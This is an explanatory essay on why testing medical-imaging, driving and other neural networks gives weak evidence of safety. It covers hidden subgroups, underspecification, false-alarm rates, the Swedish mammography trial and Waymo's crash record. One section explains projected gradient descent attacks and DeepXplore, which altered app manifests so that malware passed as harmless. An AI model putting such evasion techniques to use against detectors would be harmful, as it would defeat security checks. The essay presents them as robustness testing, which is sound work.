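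The leading commercial models have the same weakness. Asadi (2026), in *Mirage*, found that they readily describe medical images they were never given, including signs of disease. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain scans, cites Asadi's finding that such models keep 70% to 99% of their accuracy on medical image questions when the images are missing. Their scores fell markedly when Asadi told them that they had no image and should guess.

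Choosing questions by hand does not fully solve this. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models without images on 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the picture. Models of that time, including GPT-5, still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, although GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer. These results don't show that models ignore images when they have them, but they do make a high score on such questions weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

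Scores also depend heavily on where the cases come from. In *CaseScope* (2026), a test of diagnosis from tissue samples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exact diagnosis in 60.6% of cases from one source and 37.8% from another. It and the three other commercial models each scored between 36% and 41% lower on the second source than on the first. Such similar losses suggest that the second source has harder cases. A hospital that knew only the first score would still overestimate a model's accuracy on cases like those from the second source.

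### What an average conceals

A network can also fail on patients from the hospital where it was trained. For example, it could be 95% accurate on 10,000 test images but only 60% accurate on the 3% of them that show a dangerous form of the disease.

| Group | Images | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous form | 300 | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 9,320 | 380 | 96.1% |
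| All images | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The dangerous form makes up 3% of the images and 24% of the errors, but it has little effect on overall accuracy, which would be 93.2% if the network got all 300 of those images wrong and 96.2% if it got them all right. An update could even raise overall accuracy while making the network more dangerous. If accuracy on the dangerous form fell to 40% and accuracy on everything else rose by one percentage point, overall accuracy would rise to 95.4%.

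Measuring the subgroup separately takes many more images. A test set of 1,000 would include about 30 of the dangerous form, and 18 correct answers out of 30 are consistent with a true accuracy of about 42% to 78%. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either way takes about 370 images of the dangerous form, which means a random test set of more than 12,000. The developers also have to know that the subgroup exists, and someone has to label the images that belong to it.

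Researchers call the presence of such unlabelled groups hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tests for it in several sets of X-rays. One network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%. A radiologist then sorted the 643 fractures by type, which showed that the network's sensitivity was only 91.1% for cervical fractures, those in the neck of the thigh bone. These were 13% of the fractures but, by calculation from the published rates, about 7 of the 12 that the network missed.

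Their most serious example involved pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In the NIH test images, 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax already had a drain. A network with an overall AUC of 0.87 reached 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. The patients without drains are the ones who most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A network that relies on seeing the drain could also pass an external validation, since other hospitals treat the condition the same way.

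Later work has found the same pattern in newer models, though not always as strongly. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite tests of six models that learned from X-rays paired with text, all of which did better on images with drains. When they trained a new final stage for one of these models, its AUC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). They also looked closely at five images and found drains in three that the dataset listed as having none. With labels this unreliable, the small gap is not good evidence that the shortcut has gone.

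Checking accuracy by age, sex or other recorded details can reveal problems only in groups that someone thought to record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this point about failures that depend on qualities of the image itself, which clinical records leave out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried using a computer to cluster the images by the network's internal values. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had drains, against 17% in the high-error one. It found no useful division in a set of bone and joint X-rays. Seven years later, most methods for protecting a subgroup still require some knowledge of who belongs to it, a difficulty that *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses.

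### Equal scores, different networks

The equation *x* + *y* = 10 has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one. Training a network poses a similar problem on a much larger scale. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data.

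Suppose that at one hospital, every X-ray with a certain shadow on the lung also has a slight blur at the edge. A network that relies on the shadow, one that relies on the blur and one that uses both will all get the same test score. Which one the developers get may depend on the random initial weights. At a hospital whose scanner produces no blur, the network that relies on the shadow still works, but the one that relies on the blur fails. A larger test set from the original hospital would not help tell them apart.

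The pneumonia network had a different problem. Recognising the hospital raised its test score, so training would favour that shortcut every time. With underspecification, a network that avoids the shortcut can score just as well, but the developers cannot tell whether theirs avoids it.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training the same network repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. Fifty copies of a network that classifies everyday photographs all scored close to 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

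D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten copies of a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for ten copies of a network for skin conditions. Accuracy varied more than chance would predict for one of the four skin types they checked, and they described that analysis as exploratory.

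The two networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained diverged in a similar way. Their average AUCs at the NIH were 0.847 and 0.837, and the second raised only 2% more alarms than the first. At Stanford it raised 41% more, and in Hanoi 29% more. Because the two networks have different designs, this is not a pure test of underspecification. Still, a hospital choosing between them on their NIH scores would have had little warning of how differently they would behave.

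### When most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common the disease is, even if the network performs exactly as well as before. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the results for 1,000 patients are:

| Patients with the disease | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 306 | 66 | 18% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
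| 0.1% | about 1 | 100 | 99% |

When a disease is rare, a 10% error rate among the many healthy patients produces far more false alarms than the few sick patients produce correct ones. Developers often test on sets with a high proportion of sick patients, because otherwise they would need a huge number of images to include enough cases. A doctor who sees that most alarms in the test were correct may be surprised by how many are false in an ordinary clinic.

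In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately at each hospital so that the network caught about 95% of cases. At Mount Sinai, where a third of the images showed pneumonia, 49% of the alarms were correct. In Indiana, where 1% of the images showed pneumonia, only 1.3% of the alarms were correct. The network's specificity was lower in Indiana, but this explains little of the difference, because even with Mount Sinai's specificity, fewer than 2% of the Indiana alarms would have been correct.

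Hospitals can measure these effects themselves. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises them to estimate how common the disease is locally and to test a product on their own images, even if it is authorised for sale. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* also recommends adjusting the threshold where necessary and monitoring the product for as long as it is in use.

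Monitoring is harder than a one-time test because nobody yet knows the right answer for a new patient. Chapagai and colleagues looked for warning signs that require no labels and found that the most useful was the margin, the distance between a score and the threshold. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's alarms were false. Keeping only the half of the alarms with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1% but also discarded about a third of the correct alarms.

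### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that a network can help patients despite these problems comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other, a network gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low scores, two read those with high scores, and the network marked suspicious areas for them. This reduced reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

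The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, so the rate was 12% lower with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. Confirming a true reduction of 12% would take roughly 590,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as each group had in this trial.

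Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from detecting cancers that would never have caused harm. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since randomisation should have made the groups alike, most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but two years of follow-up is too short to tell.

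False alarms were still common, as expected when a disease is rare. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, and the reported rates imply that about 70% of those recalled for further tests in the AI group did not have it, compared with about 74% without AI.

A held-out test set could not have supplied this evidence. Its labels usually come from what doctors found at the time, so an image with a cancer that everyone missed may be labeled healthy. Two years of follow-up reveals many of those cancers. The trial's results also reflected how radiologists responded to the network's advice, including any tendency to follow it too readily or ignore it. Women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI, which made the comparison with current practice fair. Current practice is a much easier standard to meet than aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, since two radiologists without AI missed about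 a quarter of the cancers.

The result applies to one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The system's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, whereas many chest X-ray networks were developed on a single collection. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and Gommers said the study does not support replacing radiologists. The trial did not measure how many cancers the system would have missed on its own.

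## Failures on inputs close to those tested

A network can fail on an image that is almost identical to one it classified correctly. With many physical structures, engineers can infer untested cases from tested ones, since a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will normally carry 25. They can't assume this with software, because a program can do one thing at 799 feet and another at 801. The landing-gear team could handle this by reading the 800-foot limit in the code and testing on either side of it. A network also has boundaries between answers, but nobody can read their positions from the weights.

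### How a tiny change can flip an answer

Each pixel usually has little influence on a network's score, but small changes to many pixels can add up. Suppose that moving any one of an image's 150,528 pixel values across its full range, from 0 to 255, would change the score by only 0.01. Changing every value by 1, in whichever direction raises the score, would then add 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. That could easily turn a firm "no" into a firm "yes", and a person would not notice the difference in the image. If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. Real networks follow this arithmetic only approximately, but it explains why testers who add random noise can miss failures on inputs very close to those they tested.

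An attacker can find the right directions with the same calculation used in training, applied to the pixels instead of the weights. The attacker works out how a slight change in each pixel would alter the error, then adjusts the pixels to increase it. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeats this step many times and trims the result so that no pixel changes by more than a set limit. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) treats resistance to such changes as a basic requirement for certifying a network.

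An early attack of this kind fooled malware detectors. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had classified 93% to 99% of Android apps correctly. Its search could only add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, so the app kept working. For each network, the search started with 2,000 apps and produced 2,000 altered ones on which the three networks disagreed, and some of the malware passed as harmless.

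The main defence is to include adversarial examples in the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way with ordinary ones. The most robust network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.3% when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 3% of its range. The best ordinary network scored 99.5% on the unaltered images, so the defended one made about 13 times as many errors on them. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but defended networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

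### Fog, blur and lighting

When there is no attacker, the input changes that matter most for safety are ordinary ones, such as changes in weather, lighting, blur and camera angle. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) makes the same judgement about medical scans, where compression, noise and differences between scanners are more likely to cause failures than optimised attacks. Adversarial examples are still relevant because they prove that a network can be right about one image and wrong about a nearly identical one, but they do not show how often a camera would encounter such an image by chance.

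Pei and colleagues also ran their search on three networks that steer a car from camera images, allowing it only to brighten or darken the whole image. Starting from 2,000 road images, the search found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network. In one case, a network correctly steered left on the original image but turned right into a guardrail on a slightly darker copy. Because the search was designed to find failures, these counts do not estimate how often a change in light would cause a failure on the road.

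Newer driving networks also have trouble with bad weather. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, added severe artificial weather to recorded drives and measured how often each network's planned path would have hit something. Five of the networks gave these collision rates:

| Network | Clear images | Fog | Snow | Changed brightness |
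|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61% | 5.38% | 6.58% | 2.42% |
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.97% | 0.33% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.53% | 0.26% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| DistillDrive | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% | 0.12% |

UniAD performed well in fog, but its collision rate more than tripled in snow, so a good result in one kind of weather is weak evidence about another. These collision rates come from testing research networks' plans against recordings, not from cars in service.

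Fang and colleagues proposed adjusting an average of about 0.01% of a network's weights as it drives. This undid about a fifth of the increase in collisions caused by snow, and UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.97% to 0.84%. But the adjusted network is no longer the one that passed the tests. Under Littlewood's cautious rule for corrected programs, every adjustment would restart the count of error-free tests.

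Medical models vary even more in robustness. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied 40 kinds of change to medical images, from motion blur to the streaks that metal implants leave on CT scans. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, answered 67.0% of questions about clean images correctly and lost 36.1 points on altered ones. MedGemma, a specialised medical model, lost only 3.1 points on the same task. But when fine-tuned to locate structures in an image, MedGemma was 65.4% accurate on clean images and 22.3% accurate on altered ones. MedSAM, which outlines organs and tumours, was much steadier. After full retraining, its overlap with the correct outline was about 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and common image changes reduced this by only about 0.02. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model robust at one task will be robust at another.

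### Searching for difficult cases

A random test set contains few rare situations, and labelling more images is expensive. DeepXplore avoids the labelling by comparing several networks trained for the same job. It starts from an unlabelled image on which they agree and follows the gradient to change the image so that one network disagrees with the others. It constrains the changes to keep the image realistic, for example by changing every pixel by the same amount to imitate different lighting. If one network then steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

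On average, the method found a failure within a second on an ordinary laptop, and retraining on such images raised accuracy by up to 3%. However, it cannot find a mistake that all the networks make. This is a serious gap because Gottschalk and colleagues found that even dissimilar networks tend to err on the same inputs.

A successor, DeepTest, needs only one network. Pei, Wang and colleagues describe in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* how DeepTest adds fog or rain to a road scene and checks that the steering angle stays roughly the same. Someone has to decide how much the angle may change, since a strict limit flags harmless differences and a loose one misses real errors.

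These tools are good at proving that a network has faults. To use their results as evidence of safety, a team would also need to know when it had searched enough.

### Why neuron coverage is no substitute for MC/DC

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring how thorough a test set is by its neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. They showed that this is a stricter measure than the share of lines of code that the tests run. Processing ten random images ran every line of the code for their driving networks but activated less than 4% of the neurons.

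Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold used. In a six-unit example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input gives 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. High coverage can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every unit, and reports that errors remained even after full coverage.

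MC/DC, aviation's coverage measure, requires tests to show that each condition can affect the outcome, whereas neuron coverage requires only that each unit was active once, whether or not that affected the answer. Conditions in the landing-gear code have two possible values and a documented purpose, so engineers can trace a gap in coverage to its cause. A network unit has a continuous range of outputs and no requirement of its own, so a team that finds an inactive one cannot tell what to fix. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes adaptations of MC/DC to networks, but these have no requirements behind them either.

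Neuron coverage has also been a poor guide to faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attacks to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images. They counted a successful attack as a defect. Of 64 correlations between coverage and defects found, only 2 were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the earlier successes probably came from the adversarial search, with little contribution from the coverage target.

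DeepXplore's own results are consistent with this. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the coverage target raised coverage by only about one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues argued that the raw count is a poor measure because many disagreements have the same cause. They also found that the altered images differed from the originals by 7% to 30% more with the coverage target, and took this as a sign of more varied tests.

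Defenders of coverage can also object to how its critics define a fault. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing…”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test set of only extreme cases may find many faults and still have low coverage, since it ignores ordinary inputs. Adversarial examples are also only one kind of fault, and no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists. Harel-Canada and colleagues themselves say that they "do not claim that NC is useless", only that it is a risky target for generating tests. Others have tried to improve the measure. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020), for example, concentrates on the units that matter most to the network's decisions.

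These objections weaken the case against coverage but provide no evidence in its favor. Kim and colleagues found that one of the most sophisticated newer measures can go down when testers add tests and has no maximum. Its inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then varied by up to 10% depending on the order of the tests. A developer could not use such a measure to decide when to stop testing.

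### Why a grid of conditions leaves gaps

Another approach is to test a network systematically across the conditions it will meet. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for driving models, applies fog, rain and snow at three strengths each, but real fog varies continuously. If engineers test visibility from 50 to 500 metres in steps of 50, a network that fails only between 210 and 240 metres will pass all ten tests.

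Smaller steps would narrow the gaps between tests but never close them, and each added factor multiplies the number of tests. Ten levels for each of six factors, such as visibility, the sun's height and direction, and a pedestrian's distance, position and clothing, make 10⁶ combinations. At ten tests a second, a simulator would need 28 hours to run them. Ten factors would make 10¹⁰ combinations and take 32 years, and halving the steps for all ten would multiply that by 2¹⁰, to about 32,000 years. In general, *k* levels for each of *d* factors need *k*ᵈ tests.

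Picking combinations at random avoids this growth. The 3/*p* rule applies however many factors there are, so 2,995 random combinations without a failure give 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 combinations fail. But the failures could all lie in one small region, such as thin fog with a low sun, and a car that drove into those conditions might stay in them for an hour.

Some kinds of change to a digital image can be tested exhaustively. Because pixels have whole-number positions and values, rotating a picture by every angle up to five degrees produces only a finite number of different images. Pei, Wang and colleagues built a tool, VeriVis, that checks them all. Each result applies only to one picture and one kind of change, and checking every image becomes infeasible when pixels can vary separately. Even in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, letting each pixel either stay the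 same or brighten by one step gives 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits.

Tests at separate points could also cover the inputs between them if engineers knew how fast the network's score can change. Suppose a pedestrian detector's score is 0.3 above its threshold at a visibility of 200 metres, and the score can never change by more than 0.01 per metre. The network will therefore detect the pedestrian at every visibility between 170 and 230 metres. Tests cannot establish that limit on the rate of change, because the score might change faster at an untested point, so engineers have to derive it from the network's weights.

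## What driverless miles on public roads have shown

On public roads, a car meets combinations of fog, low sun and half-hidden pedestrians as they occur, so nobody has to choose in advance which ones to test. Road driving also tests the complete vehicle, including its neural networks, conventional software, sensors and the people who help it remotely. But serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so measuring how often they happen takes an enormous amount of driving.

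### The miles RAND thought it would take

Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

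Accepting less than 95% confidence does not shorten the test enough. Car makers sometimes accept 50% when they test components, and at that level the requirement falls to about 64 million miles, which would still take the same 100 cars nearly three years.

A record with no deaths is also unrealistic over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock calculated what it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%. The precision of the estimate depends on how many deaths occur during the test, and a 20% margin requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the test would have to cover 8.8 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars 400 years. A car twice as safe would need twice the distance, because deaths would be half as frequent.

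Before release, a developer has only a test fleet, usually with a trained operator in each car. Driving 275 million miles that way takes either many years or a fleet so large that testing would amount to deployment. Kalra and Paddock therefore thought test driving could not demonstrate an acceptable death rate before release. Less severe outcomes are easier to measure. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to demonstrate an acceptable injury rate, and 100 cars could drive them in about two months. Kalra and Paddock recommended developing other ways to show safety, and regulations that could change as evidence came in.

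### Waymo's record since release

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and, like Google, belongs to Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It drove more than a third of those miles in the first half of 2026. In the four cities other than Atlanta, the total rose from 170.7 million to 262.7 million miles in those six months, an increase of 92 million, compared with the 11 million that RAND's imaginary fleet would have driven in the same time.

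Waymo compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
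| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. For a count of three, a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the figure of 58 expected crashes is exact, the true reduction probably lies between about 85% and 99%. The estimate is therefore imprecise, but luck cannot explain the gap between three crashes and 58. The count could also rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm that an injury was serious and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

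### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its taxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, they give most weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A Waymo that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same rate, one crashed Waymo per 100 miles, because the total includes only Waymo's own miles. Counting crashes would make Waymo look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

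Another adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, and counting these raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers by nearly half (1 / 0.68 = 1.47). Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to it.

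The mileage data do not show the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of the five cities gets much snow. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not mean that Waymo drives as well as an attentive, sober person. Waymo argues that comparing its cars with ordinary traffic is the right way to measure their effect on road safety. The Swedish mammography trial also used existing practice as its comparison.

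### What independent researchers found

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the company's crash list and mileage. Critics still want more independent evaluations. Quartz (2026), summarising a Los Angeles Times report, also mentions objections that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that there have been too few severe crashes to draw firm conclusions.

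The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covered reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving vehicles that can drive without human supervision. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a reasonable person would have, or might have, in only 159 of the crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos.

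By this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and almost equal to the human rate in Austin, although Waymo had driven little there. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall, close to Waymo's own figure.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depends on the human benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Much of the rest is probably geographical, since the IIHS benchmark covers the whole built-up region, including suburbs, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's injury-crash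 rate in San Francisco was 90% below the human rate by its own method and 76% below by the IIHS method.

Teoh and colleagues also noted that nearly half of the driverless Waymos in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes did. The IIHS sample included only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, too few to show whether the rate was higher or lower than for human drivers. The researchers had to judge the severity of crashes from short and often redacted descriptions, and Waymo supplied the mileage.

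IIHS president David Harkey concluded that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, 2026). He added that the current system of data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### Why deaths are still too few to compare

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation. If none of its cars had been in a fatal crash, the upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes, at 95% confidence, would be 3 / 271.3 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

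However, news reports describe two fatal crashes in that period. On 19 January 2025 (Understanding AI, *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*), a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo. A passenger in another vehicle died, according to NBC Bay Area. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn and yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then hit and killed the rider and drove away (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona*, 2025). *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a later death, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a Waymo's path. That death is not in the total, which ends in June and does not include Dallas.

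With two fatal crashes, the multiple in the formula rises from 3 to 6.3, and the upper limit becomes 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If the news reports missed a third fatal crash, the upper limit would be 2.9.

The IIHS data allow a closer comparison with these limits than RAND's 1.09, which counts deaths on all American roads rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. In Waymo's areas, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This is encouraging, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the calculation ignores differences between the streets where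 Waymo drives and the rest of each region.

By these accounts, a human driver or rider caused each of the crashes. Counting only fatal crashes that a Waymo caused would restore the limit of 1.1, but a fair comparison would then need a human rate that also left out blameless drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. It points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a simulation can show that the software avoids typical human mistakes, but past human crashes contain no examples of mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

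At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would need nearly 50 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles in RAND's other calculation.

### One record, many versions

Waymo's total includes miles driven by every version of its software since the driverless service began. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, each software change would restart the count. A version used for three months at the early 2026 pace would drive about 46 million miles, a sixth of what RAND's calculation requires.

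Starting from zero with each version is probably too strict, since successive versions have much in common. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each part for useful statistics, and that researchers routinely pool versions when they study other safety technology, such as automatic braking. But pooling can hide a bad update. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

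In a June 2026 update, Waymo reported that its safety had remained consistent as it began serving airports, connected its service areas around San Francisco, and drove enough in Atlanta to produce a statistically significant result there. This makes it more plausible that the record will carry over to similar cities, though it is still weak evidence about safety in snow or on freeways.

Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether to release a new version. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Waymo uses its crash record afterwards as a check. By the time that record was long enough to be convincing, the cars had been driving on public roads for years, so it could not have provided the proof of safety before deployment that RAND thought impossible.

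### School buses as a test of repair

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator NHTSA, Waymo attributed the error to a software release dated 20 August. The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and as a result it sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus and should move.

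The two parts of the software had worked together acceptably until one of them changed. Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

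The violations continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. A remote assistant in Michigan, prompted by the car to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Correcting the software's rule about blocking buses could not have prevented this, because the system relied on the assistant's mistaken answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers set a poor standard for comparison here.

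On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall repair was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the repair failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

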